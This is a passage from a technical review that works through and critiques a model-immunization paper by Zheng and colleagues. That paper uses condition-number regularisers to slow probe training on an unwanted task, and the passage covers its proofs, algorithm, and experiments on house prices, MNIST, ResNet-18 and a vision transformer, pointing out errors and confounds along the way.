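The sum on the right equals $\sigma_{\theta,i}^2\,u_i^\top K u_i = v_i^\top H v_i$, which is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $H$ in the basis given by the columns of $V$. For an invertible $\theta$, these entries are the singular values of $H$ only if the off-diagonal entries in that basis are zero, which requires the columns of $U$ to diagonalise $K$.

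The proof in the paper's appendix does not close this gap. It divides each row of the matrix $\Sigma U^\top K^{1/2}$, written in the axes of $K$, by its length, then assumes that the result has perpendicular rows and columns. Scaling rows to length one does not make them perpendicular, and the proof gives no other reason why they should be. It also puts the lengths on the wrong side of the product, where they rescale columns instead of rows.

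A small example shows that the formula's error can be large. In this example, $K$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and the backbone rotates the inputs by 45 degrees and then doubles the first resulting number. The formula gives singular values of 202 and 50.5, so a condition number of 4. The actual singular values are about 250.9 and 1.6, and the condition number is about 157.

Diagonal entries of a matrix like $H$ lie between its smallest and largest singular values, so the formula can understate the condition number but never overstate it. A large value from the formula therefore still proves that a task is badly conditioned, but the original task may be badly conditioned even when the value is small. The mistake does not affect the reported immunization ratios or the training algorithm, since both use $H$ itself.

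Zheng and colleagues conclude from the formula, and repeat on their conference slides, that immunization depends on the relative angle between the singular vectors of the two datasets. They add that if the singular vectors, sorted by singular value, all line up, no $\theta$ can maximise the unwanted task's condition number and minimise the original task's at the same time. If this means that the two condition numbers cannot both improve, the example of brightness and redness contradicts it. Brightness is the larger direction in both datasets and redness the smaller, so the singular vectors line up perfectly. The backbone still lowers the original task's condition number from 100 to 1 and raises the unwanted task's from 4 to 25.

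Taken literally, the remark is true but has little to do with alignment. The unwanted task's condition number grows without limit as $\theta$ gets closer to removing a direction. But when the original task's condition number is at its minimum of 1, the unwanted task's is at most $\kappa(M)$, whatever the angles.

Angles affect the height of the ceiling. If the squares in the unwanted task added up to 1 for brightness and 4 for redness, rather than 4 and 1, $\kappa(M)$ would be 400 instead of 25. For given amounts of spread, perfect alignment gives the lowest ceiling. But the ceiling is 1 only if the spreads are also proportional, so a defender should compute $\kappa(M)$ instead of comparing angles.

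### Why the best accuracy does not change

If $\theta$ is invertible, the probe's weights can undo it, because the weights $\theta^{-1}v$ on the features give the same scores as $v$ on the raw inputs. Clause (c) then holds exactly for the original task, and the best accuracy on the unwanted task does not change either. In the example, the probe's weight for brightness only has to be ten times larger.

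This result has limits because a real backbone outputs far fewer numbers than it takes in, so it is not invertible and can discard what the unwanted task needs. Rounding can have a similar effect even when $\theta$ is mathematically invertible. 32-bit floating-point numbers carry about seven significant digits, so if a backbone shrinks a direction by a factor of a hundred million and then mixes it with the others, the stored features no longer contain it. An online service that rounds its features more coarsely would lose the direction after much less shrinking.

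A user with few photographs may also get a different predictor, however long the training lasts. With two photographs for each of the 196 car models, there are 392 equations for the 512 weights of each class, so many probes fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, which depends on $\theta$. Suppose that the only training picture has a brightness and a redness of 1, and a label of 1. In a probe trained on the raw inputs, brightness and redness each contribute half of the score. In a probe trained on the features, redness contributes 99%. If the labels of new pictures depend on brightness, the second probe will be less accurate on them, even though a better probe on the features exists.

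### Early stopping and weight decay

Users usually stop training a probe before its loss stops falling, and many add weight decay, a penalty on large weights with strength $\lambda$. Early stopping and weight decay reduce the risk of fitting noise, but they also make the defender's change more effective.

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) gives exact formulas for squared error, assuming gradient descent starts from zero and takes very small steps. Training time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by their size. In a direction with curvature $s$, a probe stopped at time $t$ has learned a fraction $1-e^{-ts}$ of the full solution, while a probe trained with weight decay of strength $\lambda$ ends at a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$. Both fractions are smallest in directions with low curvature, where the defender has put part of the unwanted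 task.

Take the entries of $K_U$ in the example as averages per picture instead of sums. The backbone lowers the curvature for brightness from 4 to 0.04, and the two fractions change as follows:

| Share of the brightness signal learned | Raw inputs | After the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at $t=10$ | nearly 100% | 33% |
| Stopping at $t=100$ | nearly 100% | 98% |
| Weight decay, $\lambda=0.1$ | 98% | 29% |
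| Weight decay, $\lambda=0.001$ | nearly 100% | 98% |

The rows for $t=10$ and $\lambda=0.1$ are similar because early stopping and weight decay act in much the same way when $\lambda=1/t$. Ali and colleagues prove that, at this setting, the expected squared error in the weights with early stopping is at most 1.69 times the error with weight decay.

Training for longer can fix a probe that was stopped too early, but not one limited by weight decay, because the penalty changes where training ends. The penalty also adds $\lambda$ to every curvature, which lowers the condition number in the example from 25 to about 8. The probe then converges sooner, but to worse weights. Its accuracy levels off at a low value, which could easily be mistaken for removal of the information. Lowering $\lambda$ would distinguish the two.

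A smaller penalty does little harm when there are many photographs. With only a few, the user may need the penalty to avoid fitting noise, and lowering it enough to recover brightness would remove almost all of that protection for redness. The alteration can then reduce accuracy on new photographs even after the user has tuned $\lambda$.

A user can avoid this dilemma by whitening the features, which means rescaling and rotating them until they are uncorrelated and have equal spread. This requires no labels or knowledge of $\theta$, only enough photographs to estimate $\theta^\top K_U\theta$ well. Whitening gives the same result for every invertible $\theta$, up to a rotation, and a rotation doesn't affect gradient descent from zero or weight decay. The probe therefore trains exactly as it would on whitened raw inputs, with a condition number of 1. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for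 Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for networks in general, that an attacker with sufficient knowledge can restore fast training under a broad class of defences that work by slowing it, though this increases the model's size linearly.

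## Training a network so that one task becomes badly conditioned

Because no formula gives the best backbone for a deep network, Zheng and colleagues use gradient descent to look for a suitable one. Their objective adds two penalties to the ordinary training loss:

$$\min_{\omega,\theta}\;\lambda_U R_{\text{ill}}\big(H_U(\theta)\big)+\lambda_O R_{\text{well}}\big(H_O(\theta)\big)+\mathcal L(D_O,\omega,\theta)$$

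Here $\omega$ is the weights of the original task's final layer, and the constants $\lambda_U$ and $\lambda_O$ set the strength of the penalties. The first penalty makes the unwanted task badly conditioned, the second keeps the original task well conditioned, and the loss $\mathcal L$ preserves accuracy on the original task. The second penalty uses only the original task's pictures, so the objective, like the definition of an immunized model, does not protect any third task.

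### The two regularisers

A penalty of this kind is called a regulariser. The condition number itself has a drawback as a regulariser. Nenov, Haider and Balazs (2024) point out in *(Almost) Smooth Sailing* that it is discontinuous, because it ignores singular values that are exactly zero. A matrix with a single nonzero singular value therefore counts as perfectly conditioned, although it is nearly useless as a network layer.

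They propose a smoother substitute for a matrix $S$ with singular values $\sigma_i$, where $p$ is the smaller of its two dimensions:

$$R_{\text{well}}(S)=\tfrac12\|S\|_2^2-\tfrac1{2p}\|S\|_F^2=\tfrac12\Big(\sigma_{\max}^2-\tfrac1p\sum_i\sigma_i^2\Big)$$

This is half the gap between the largest and the average squared singular value. It is zero only if all $p$ singular values are equal. A gradient step on $S$ shrinks the largest singular value and enlarges all the others by a common factor, which pulls the largest towards the average.

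Nenov and colleagues designed $R_{\text{well}}$ to make networks less sensitive to noise. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, it lowered the condition number of the first layer from 43 to 1.5. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 96.8% on clean pictures and rose from 71.9% to 74.3% on very noisy ones.

Zheng and colleagues add a counterpart that makes conditioning worse. With $k$ as the rank of $S$, it is

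$$R_{\text{ill}}(S)=\frac{1}{\tfrac1{2k}\|S\|_F^2-\tfrac12\sigma_{\min}^2}$$

The penalty's denominator, called $g$ below, is half the gap between the average squared singular value and the smallest nonzero one, so training can lower the penalty by widening this gap. A gradient step on $S$ does this by shrinking the smallest singular value and enlarging the others.

$R_{\text{ill}}$ is a poor guide to the condition number. For singular values 5, 4 and 1, $R_{\text{ill}}$ is 0.154. Lowering the smallest value to 0.1 raises the condition number from 5 to 50 but lowers $R_{\text{ill}}$ only to 0.146. Doubling all three original values leaves the condition number at 5 but lowers $R_{\text{ill}}$ to 0.038. Training can therefore reduce this penalty just by making the features larger. Similarly, $R_{\text{well}}$ falls when the features shrink.

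The scale of the features also helps explain why the two constants differ so much in the house-price experiment, where $\lambda_O$ was 100 and $\lambda_U$ was ten million. A Hessian summed over many examples has large singular values. $R_{\text{ill}}$ is the reciprocal of a squared quantity of that size, so it would barely affect training without a large constant.

### One update, step by step

The defender supplies images and labels for the original task, images for the unwanted task, a learning rate $\eta$, the two constants, and starting values for $\theta$ and $\omega$. The unwanted task's images don't need labels because the probe's Hessian doesn't depend on them, so this data is easier to collect.

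Before training starts, lines 1 and 2 of Algorithm 1 compute the covariances $K_O=X_O^\top X_O$ and $K_U=X_U^\top X_U$. Each round then has three steps.

Line 4 updates the original task's final layer by ordinary gradient descent:

$$\omega_{t+1}=\omega_t-\eta\nabla_\omega\mathcal L(\omega_t,\theta_t)$$

Line 5 computes the Hessians for the current backbone, $H_O=\theta_t^\top K_O\theta_t$ and $H_U=\theta_t^\top K_U\theta_t$. Line 6 updates the backbone with three gradients at once:

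$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal L-\eta\lambda_O K_O^{-1}\nabla_\theta R_{\text{well}}(H_O)-\eta\lambda_U K_U^{-1}\nabla_\theta R_{\text{ill}}(H_U)$$

The inverse covariances are there because training changes $\theta$, whereas the regularisers are functions of $H=\theta^\top K\theta$. With $d$ inputs, and $v_1$ as the singular vector that belongs to the largest singular value $\sigma_1$, the gradient of $R_{\text{well}}$ is

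$$\nabla_\theta R_{\text{well}}(H)=2K\theta\Big(\sigma_1v_1v_1^\top-\tfrac1d H\Big)$$

Multiplying by $K^{-1}$ cancels the $K$ at the front, which would otherwise distort the step by an amount that depends on the data. This leaves $\theta$ times a matrix with the same singular vectors as $H$, so the step rescales the singular values without changing those vectors. The same cancellation works for $R_{\text{ill}}$.

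For the earlier Hessian with singular values 5, 4 and 1, one such step for $R_{\text{ill}}$ with $\eta\lambda_U/g^2=0.1$ changes the values to about 8.9, 6.4 and 0.75, raising the condition number from 5 to 11.8. More of this increase comes from the steepest direction getting steeper than from the shallowest getting shallower. Each step shrinks the smallest value by a fraction roughly proportional to that value, so the shrinking slows as the shallowest direction flattens.

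Libraries such as PyTorch normally differentiate one total loss in a single backward pass, but line 6 multiplies two of its three gradients by different matrices. Zheng and colleagues avoid separate update steps by inserting a "dummy layer", which passes its input forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by the inverse covariance on the way back. The library can then combine all three terms in one pass.

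The paper's pseudo-code implements this as a linear layer with a switch for the extra multiplication. In the linear experiments, this layer is the backbone. The layer uses $(X^\top X+\epsilon I)^{-1}$, with a small $\epsilon$, instead of the exact inverse. A correction like this is necessary for images of handwritten digits because many pixels near the edges never change, so $K$ has no inverse.

The pseudo-code also seems to contain a mistake. PyTorch stores $\theta$ transposed, so the inverse should multiply the stored gradient from the right, but the printed code multiplies it from the left. The program still runs because the backbone is square, but $K$ no longer cancels. The code that produced the published results may not have this mistake.

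### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 4.1 concerns $R_{\text{ill}}$ applied to a matrix that training can change directly. If the smallest nonzero singular value is unique, $R_{\text{ill}}$ is differentiable, and any gradient step of size

$$0<\eta<\frac{k}{k-1}\,g^2$$

strictly increases the condition number. Nenov and colleagues had already proved the counterpart for $R_{\text{well}}$: if the largest singular value is unique, a small enough step lowers the condition number.

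Two other parts of Theorem 4.1 are weaker than they look. One states that $R_{\text{ill}}$ is zero exactly when the condition number is infinite. This holds if the largest singular value grows without limit, but not if the smallest one shrinks towards zero, as the example with 5, 4 and 0.1 shows. The other part is the bound

$$\frac1{\log\kappa(S)}\le\sigma_{\max}^2R_{\text{ill}}(S)$$

The right-hand side is never below 2, because $g$ cannot exceed $\sigma_{\max}^2/2$. So even at its strongest, the bound guarantees only that the condition number is at least $e^{1/2}$, or about 1.65. The theoretical case for $R_{\text{ill}}$ therefore depends on the guarantee for each step.

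Theorem 4.3 carries the step guarantees over to $\theta$, provided that the update includes the inverse covariance. For the original task, the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of $H_O$ must be unique, and the step must satisfy

$$0<\eta_O<\min\left\{\frac{1}{(1-\frac1d)\sigma_1},\;\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1\sigma_2}-\sigma_2}{\frac2d\sigma_2^2}\right\}$$

The original task's condition number then falls. For the unwanted task, the smallest nonzero singular value of $H_U$ must be unique, and the condition number rises if

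$$0<\eta_U<\frac{g^2}{1-2\sigma_{\min}/k}$$

Random matrices almost always satisfy the uniqueness conditions. But $R_{\text{well}}$ works by bringing the largest singular value closer to the next one, and as the gap between them closes, the second limit on $\eta_O$ shrinks to zero. The guarantee therefore covers smaller and smaller steps as the regulariser succeeds.

The printed limits are also too generous. Suppose that $d=2$ and that $H_O$ has singular values 4 and 1. The theorem allows any step below 0.5. The proof's own formulas for the new singular values are

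$$\sigma_1'=\sigma_1\Big(1-2\eta_O\big(1-\tfrac1d\big)\sigma_1\Big)^2,\qquad \sigma_2'=\sigma_2\Big(1+\tfrac{2\eta_O}{d}\sigma_2\Big)^2$$

With a step of 0.24, they give 0.0064 and 1.54, so the condition number rises from 4 to 240. The step shrinks the largest value so much that it becomes the smallest. A step of 0.05 lowers the condition number to 2.3, as intended. The limit for the unwanted task has a similar problem, because the printed denominator has 1 where the proof's inequality requires $\sigma_{\min}$. Both guarantees still hold for small enough steps, but the paper doesn't check whether the steps in its experiments were small enough.

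Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap in the guarantees. Each one covers a step on one regulariser alone, whereas line 6 combines both regularisers with the gradient of the ordinary loss. A step that improves the original task's conditioning also changes the features of the unwanted task's pictures, and the theorem does not cover this. They say keeping the balance between the two condition numbers depends on choosing the constants well.

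The two regularisers can conflict in the example of brightness and redness. On the raw inputs, redness is the shallow direction for the unwanted task, so $R_{\text{ill}}$ shrinks it. Brightness is the steep direction for the original task, so $R_{\text{well}}$ shrinks it. The best backbone divides brightness by ten, but brightness must first pass through half its original size, where the unwanted task's curvatures are equal and $R_{\text{ill}}$ is infinite. Small steps on the two regularisers cannot cross that point from the raw inputs. This barrier matters much less with dozens of inputs, because $R_{\text{ill}}$ is infinite only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Zheng and colleagues also started their linear backbones from random weights, which may already lie on the useful side of the barrier.

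Another limitation, noted in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, is that the version for deep networks uses only the Hessian of a probe on the features, not the Hessian over all trainable weights. The probe's Hessian is the right one for a user who trains only a probe with squared error.

### Three rival methods

Zheng and colleagues compare their algorithm with three others. The simplest, "$R_{\text{ill}}$ Only", runs gradient descent on $R_{\text{ill}}(H_U)$ alone, to test whether the objective's terms for the original task are needed.

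IMMA is adapted from Zheng and Yeh's method for text-to-image models. Like the task blocking of Henderson and colleagues, the original method has two levels. The lower level imitates the user's fine-tuning, and the upper level changes the released weights to raise the loss after fine-tuning. Running the imitation to the end in every round would require too much computation, so Zheng and Yeh run one gradient step of it per round, continuing from the previous round's result.

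In IMMA's version for classifiers, the upper level maximises the loss on the unwanted task minus the loss on the original one. As described in the later paper, the lower level updates the backbone $\theta$, not the probe's weights $w$. It therefore simulates a user who fine-tunes the backbone, whereas the experiments concern users who keep it frozen. IMMA is also designed to produce a high loss after training, but the main score in the comparison is a ratio of condition numbers. A low score shows that IMMA does not change the conditioning as desired, but it may still hinder users in other ways.

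The third comparison method, "Opt $\kappa$", minimises $\kappa(H_O)-\kappa(H_U)$ directly by gradient descent. It has the same goal as the full method but does not replace the condition numbers with smoother substitutes. When the smallest singular value is close to zero, a slight change in it can greatly alter the condition number, so the gradients can become very large. The larger of the two condition numbers can also dominate the difference.

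### House prices

The first experiment used the table of house prices. The unwanted task was to predict sale price, and the original task was to predict lot size. Zheng and colleagues replaced missing values with zeros, turned categories into numbers and standardised the columns. The backbone was a 79 by 79 matrix. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The main text gives the length of training as 100 passes through the data, but the appendix gives it as 1,000.

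The table shows the factor by which each condition number changed relative to the raw inputs, and the resulting RIR.

| Method | Unwanted task | Original task | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_{\text{ill}}$ Only | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.2 |
| IMMA | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Opt $\kappa$ | 1.5 | 0.016 | 92.6 |
| Full method | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356.2 |

$R_{\text{ill}}$ Only harmed both tasks because it does not use the original task's data. It shrinks whichever direction is shallowest for the unwanted task, even if the original task depends on that direction too. In the brightness and redness example, it would shrink redness, which is the shallow direction for both tasks. Dividing redness by ten multiplies both condition numbers by 100, from 4 to 400 for the unwanted task and from 100 to 10,000 for the original task, so the ratio of the two increases is 1.

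Zheng and colleagues count Opt $\kappa$ as a success because of its ratio of 92.6. But it raised the unwanted task's condition number by only about 50%. Nearly all of the ratio comes from the original task, whose condition number fell about 60-fold. The full method's advantage is clearer in the first column, where its factor is 12 times that of Opt $\kappa$.

Even so, a 19-fold increase is a small obstacle on a problem of this size, because a user can find the best weights directly by solving 79 linear equations. The comparison also leaves out the best linear backbone, $K_O^{-1/2}$, which would have shown how close 356 is to the highest ratio possible with these data.

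### Handwritten digits

The second experiment used MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Zheng and colleagues formed ten two-class tasks, one per digit. They paired each task, as the original, with each of the other nine, as the unwanted task, which gave 90 ordered pairs. They used three random seeds.

It is not entirely clear which pictures belonged to each task, because the main text describes ten separate tasks while the appendix describes a dataset made from two chosen digits. The original and unwanted tasks must still have used different pictures, because every method would have scored exactly 1 if the pictures had been the same.

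| Method | Unwanted task | Original task | Mean RIR | Failed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_{\text{ill}}$ Only | 14.8 | 8.7 | 1.9 | 90 |
| IMMA | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 89 |
| Opt $\kappa$ | 3.2 | 0.76 | 69.7 | 32 |
| Full method | 6.3 | 0.15 | 70.0 | 0 |

Opt $\kappa$ and the full method have almost the same mean ratio, but Opt $\kappa$ failed on 32 pairs, so its ratios on the other 58 must have averaged over 100. The standard deviation of its mean ratio was 54, against 3.3 for the full method, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that Opt $\kappa$ is sensitive to its random starting weights. Reliability is an advantage for a defender, who releases one network and cannot rely on an average over many attempts. The failure count is inexact, however, because a pair counts as a success when its ratio is "much greater than 1", with no stated threshold.

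Much of the full method's ratio again comes from making the original task easier. The unwanted task's condition number rose about sixfold, less than half the increase under $R_{\text{ill}}$ Only.

The training also departed from the theory because Zheng and colleagues used Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight, so the rescaling of singular values behind Theorem 4.3 no longer holds exactly. For the linear models, they tried four learning rates and reported the best result. They also tried several multiples of the regularising constants. The comparison is fair only if the rival methods were tuned as thoroughly, which the paper does not document.

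On the house prices, the full method also slowed the probe for the unwanted task more than Opt $\kappa$ did. For the digits, Zheng and colleagues report only condition numbers. These show that the algorithm can move two condition numbers in opposite directions on all 90 pairs, but not how much longer a user would have to train.

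## Results on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer

The backbone in the house-price and digit experiments was a single matrix, unlike the networks that developers publish for reuse. Zheng and colleagues therefore also tested their method on two pretrained networks from a public library, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). ImageNet was the original task for both, and the unwanted task was either Stanford Cars or Country211.

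Immunization retrained only the last two convolutional blocks of ResNet-18 and only the final transformer block of the ViT. It made three passes through the unwanted task's photographs for ResNet-18 and two for the ViT, at a learning rate of 0.00001. Each step paired a batch of these photographs with a batch from ImageNet. Stanford Cars has 8,144 training photographs. If the paired batches were the same size, which the paper does not specify, immunizing ResNet-18 against this task used about 24,000 ImageNet photographs, or about 2% of ImageNet's training set.

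Every run was repeated with three random seeds. All the runs on one architecture started from the same pretrained weights, so the spread between seeds does not measure how much the results would vary from one pretrained network to another.

### What the linear theory no longer guarantees

A fully trained final layer can undo an invertible linear change, but deep networks also contain nonlinear steps that it cannot undo. ResNet-18, for example, uses the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Suppose a filter responds to two car models with 0.3 and 0.5, and retraining lowers all its responses by 0.6. Both responses become negative, the ReLU sets them to zero, and the filter no longer distinguishes the two models. If retraining had lowered the responses by only 0.2, they would be 0.1 and 0.3, and a probe could still tell the models apart.

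Training can therefore remove information from a deep network as well as slow down a probe. This loss can also lower ImageNet accuracy, because the filter may have helped separate ImageNet categories. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a nonlinear network's retained accuracy, so they measure it.

The guarantee for each training step also no longer holds. It relies on cancelling the data covariance $K$, which links the backbone's weights to the Hessian $\theta^\top K\theta$. In a deep network, the Hessian is $\tilde X(\theta)^\top\tilde X(\theta)$, where the feature matrix $\tilde X$ depends on the weights in a complicated way, so there is no fixed $K$ to cancel. A small step on one of the regularisers may therefore move the condition number in the wrong direction.

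The convergence bound still applies after release, because the user trains a linear layer on a fixed table of features. With squared error, the probe's Hessian is still $\tilde X^\top\tilde X$. With cross-entropy, the more common loss for classification, the Hessian also depends on the probe's current predictions, so $\tilde X^\top\tilde X$ only roughly indicates how fast the probe converges.

Nonlinearity gives the defender some extra freedom. The linear method is limited because a matrix applies the same transformation to every picture, whereas a deep network could flatten the features of cars and leave those of dogs unchanged. But tasks that differ only in their labels still have the same features, so their conditioning stays equal, as in the linear case.

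### Condition numbers and ImageNet accuracy

The tables show the factor by which each condition number changed relative to the initial network, the relative immunization ratio (RIR), and the ImageNet accuracy. Figures after ± are standard deviations over the three seeds.

**ResNet-18** (initial ImageNet accuracy 68.24%)

| Unwanted task | Method | Factor, unwanted task | Factor, ImageNet | RIR | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
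|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | $R_{\text{ill}}$ Only | 1.88 | 1.79 | 1.06 ± 0.03 | 63.84 ± 0.29 |
| Cars | IMMA | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.97 ± 0.002 | 63.57 ± 0.23 |
| Cars | Opt $\kappa$ | 1.22 | 0.80 | 1.53 ± 0.02 | 63.65 ± 0.15 |
| Cars | Full method | 2.39 | 0.70 | 3.47 ± 0.36 | 62.36 ± 0.17 |
| Country211 | $R_{\text{ill}}$ Only | 20.73 | 20.68 | 1.04 ± 0.05 | 62.17 ± 1.60 |
| Country211 | IMMA | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 67.03 ± 0.15 |
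| Country211 | Opt $\kappa$ | 1.54 | 1.05 | 1.47 ± 0.04 | 66.81 ± 0.12 |
| Country211 | Full method | 3.29 | 0.40 | 8.71 ± 0.67 | 65.01 ± 0.14 |

**Vision transformer** (initial ImageNet accuracy 81.78%)

| Unwanted task | Method | Factor, unwanted task | Factor, ImageNet | RIR | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | $R_{\text{ill}}$ Only | 13.12 | 4.10 | 3.34 ± 0.05 | 82.21 ± 0.04 |
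| Cars | IMMA | 1.42 | 2.09 | 0.70 ± 0.01 | 81.89 ± 0.01 |
| Cars | Opt $\kappa$ | 3.60 | 0.17 | 26.4 ± 2.8 | 82.51 ± 0.09 |
| Cars | Full method | 7.95 | 0.32 | 34.5 ± 0.9 | 82.79 ± 0.20 |
| Country211 | $R_{\text{ill}}$ Only | 69.29 | 63.52 | 1.12 ± 0.10 | 80.73 ± 0.13 |
| Country211 | IMMA | 6.24 | 7.60 | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 82.47 ± 0.04 |
| Country211 | Opt $\kappa$ | 4.59 | 0.30 | 16.5 ± 5.2 | 82.79 ± 0.02 |
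| Country211 | Full method | 20.89 | 0.70 | 41.3 ± 1.0 | 83.17 ± 0.08 |

The full method had the highest RIR in all four settings. The unwanted task became only 2.4 to 3.3 times worse conditioned on ResNet-18, and 8 to 21 times worse on the ViT. If the convergence bound is roughly accurate, a user who needed 50 passes to learn to classify the cars on the original ResNet-18 would need about 120 on the altered one. With stored features, the extra passes take seconds.

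The rest of each ratio comes from better conditioning on ImageNet. This would help someone training a new ImageNet layer from scratch, but not people who use the network's existing layer, which is already trained. It may also be a rough sign that other harmless tasks would train well, but Zheng and colleagues did not test any.

The ViT's ratios of 34.5 and 41.3 are also higher than the values of about 25 and 30 obtained by dividing the average factors in the other columns. The spread between seeds is too small to explain this gap. The gap probably arises because the published ratio is an average of ratios from many small groups of photographs.

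### Probe accuracy on Stanford Cars

To measure suppression directly, Zheng and colleagues trained probes on the Stanford Cars features for 50 passes and plotted their test accuracy. On both networks, the probe did worst on the features from the full method. They published these results only as curves, so the paper gives no suppression figure in percentage points. They report no probe accuracy for Country211, so no trained probe supports the highest ratio for either network. Li and colleagues later tested the method on ResNet-18, with Stanford Cars among the unwanted tasks, but not on a ViT.

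The ViT curves do not fit the table. $R_{\text{ill}}$ Only multiplied the condition number for the cars by 13 and the full method by only 8, so the probe should have learned more slowly after $R_{\text{ill}}$ Only, but it did worse after the full method. Zheng and colleagues present the curves as evidence that a larger increase in the condition number means stronger immunization, but these two methods came out in the opposite order.

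The condition number may be a poor predictor of speed here, because it does not depend on the labels. The full method may also have removed some of the information about cars, which would lower the probe's accuracy no matter how fast it learned. Training probes to convergence on both sets of features would show which explanation is right.

### The loss on ResNet-18

When Stanford Cars was the unwanted task, the full method reduced ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy by 5.9 percentage points. The comparison methods reduced it by 4.4 to 4.7 points, although none had an RIR above 1.6. IMMA reduced it by 4.7 points even though it left the cars task slightly better conditioned than before. So roughly three quarters of the full method's loss also occurred without effective suppression, and the full method lost only 1.2 to 1.5 points more than the comparison methods.

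Most of the 5.9-point loss must come from categories such as animals and household objects, so damage to the features of cars cannot explain it. ImageNet has only ten or so car categories, which could account for at most one point even if the network got every photograph in them wrong.

On Country211, suppression came with more loss. IMMA and Opt $\kappa$ lost 1.2 and 1.4 points, whereas the full method lost 3.2. $R_{\text{ill}}$ Only lost 6.1 points, and its results varied much more between seeds.

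The paper has no control network trained further without the regularisers, and it is unclear whether $R_{\text{ill}}$ Only and Opt $\kappa$ kept the ordinary ImageNet loss during training. The cause of the shared drop of 4 to 5 points on Cars is therefore not established. Ordinary training is unlikely to be the cause, because such a short run at such a low learning rate would normally change a trained network very little.

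Batch normalisation could be responsible, although nobody has tested this. ResNet-18's batch normalisation layers subtract an average from each filter's responses and divide by their spread. During training, these layers use the average and spread of the current batch and keep running values of both for use on test photographs. In PyTorch, the running values change whenever the network is in training mode, even in layers with frozen weights. Each batch normally replaces a tenth of the old value, so less than 1% of the original is left after 50 batches.

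If the car photographs passed through ResNet-18 in this mode, the running values would have drifted towards those of cars, and the network would have normalised ImageNet's test photographs incorrectly. This would have reduced every method's accuracy by about the same amount, which fits the similar losses on Cars. The pictures in Country211 are more varied and probably closer to ImageNet's, which fits the smaller losses of IMMA and Opt $\kappa$ there. A defender could check this by recomputing the running values on ImageNet photographs after immunization, which needs no labels or further training. If this restored most of the lost accuracy, the method would reduce ImageNet accuracy much less than the table suggests.

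### The gain on the vision transformer

The ViT's ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.0 point when the unwanted task was Cars and by 1.4 points when it was Country211. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a nonlinear network can be immunized without becoming worse at its other task. The ImageNet results support that conclusion for this ViT, but they do not show that immunization caused the improvement, because accuracy also rose in five of the six runs with comparison methods. IMMA raised it by 0.7 points on Country211, although its RIR there was below 1. Opt $\kappa$ raised it by 0.7 points on Cars and 1.0 point on Country211, compared with 1.0 and 1.4 points for the full method.

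$R_{\text{ill}}$ Only raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 points on Cars, even though its stated objective does not reward ImageNet accuracy. This is probably because the ImageNet final layer, or the whole trainable part of the network, was still learning from ImageNet during these runs. The initial ViT may have had room to improve.

Without a control, it is also unclear how the regularisers affected accuracy. If the same training without them would have brought the ViT to 84%, immunizing it against Country211 lowered its final accuracy by 0.8 points, even though accuracy ended up higher than it started. If plain training would have reached only 82%, the regularisers helped. Zheng and colleagues also used test accuracy to help decide when to stop training, which inflates the reported accuracy, though probably only slightly because they had just two or three passes to choose from.

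### Why the two networks may differ

In a comparison of one ViT with one ResNet-18, the ViT had larger condition-number ratios and kept its ImageNet accuracy better. The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the two networks differ in many other ways.

| | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 512 | 768 |
| Weights in the backbone | about 11 million | about 86 million |
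| Share of them retrained | at least 75% | about 8% |
| Normalisation | over a batch of pictures | within each picture |
| Passes through the unwanted task | 3 | 2 |
| Constant $\lambda_U$ | 2 million | 100 or 300 million |

The shares of retrained weights follow from the layer sizes. ResNet-18's last two blocks contain about 8.4 million weights, and if "blocks" in the paper means the network's larger stages, the share is closer to 94%. Close relatives of the ViT have about 86.6 million weights in total, according to the library's release notes (copied on Ecosyste.ms), and one of the ViT's twelve blocks has about 7 million. The two networks therefore had similar numbers of retrained weights. But the ViT kept eleven of its twelve blocks unchanged, which may have protected its ImageNet accuracy.

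More features could help by making it easier for the two tasks to use different directions. Training could then flatten directions that matter for cars but hardly matter for ImageNet. Comparing two ResNets, or two ViTs, with different numbers of features would test this.

The pretraining probably differed as well. Zheng and colleagues describe both networks as pretrained on ImageNet, but the library's name for the ViT, vit_base_patch16_clip_224, refers to CLIP, a method that trains networks on web pictures and their captions. Captions often mention car makes and places, so a network trained on them may represent both in more detail than ImageNet requires. That could make it easier to worsen the conditioning of either task with little harm to the ImageNet task. CLIP pretraining could also explain why further training on ImageNet still helped. Zheng and colleagues do not specify which of the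 library's weights for this model they used.

Normalisation may also affect how far training can lower $R_{\text{ill}}$ just by enlarging the features. The ViT's final normalisation layer resets the scale of each image's features, which mostly prevents this as long as that layer's own weights stay fixed. ResNet-18 has no such layer after its last block, so more of its training may have gone into enlarging the features. Reporting the size of the features before and after immunization would be enough to check this.

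The ratios are also relative to each deep network's initial condition numbers, which Zheng and colleagues do not give. If the condition number for the cars started at 100 on the ViT and 1,000 on ResNet-18, the full method would have raised it to about 800 and 2,400. The probe on ResNet-18 would then still be worse conditioned, despite the much lower RIR.

A fairer comparison would use a convolutional network and a ViT with the same pretraining data, similar ImageNet accuracy and the same number of features, and retrain the same share of each. CLIP weights for larger ResNets are publicly available and could be used to test at least the difference in pretraining.

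## Limiting what long training of a probe can gain

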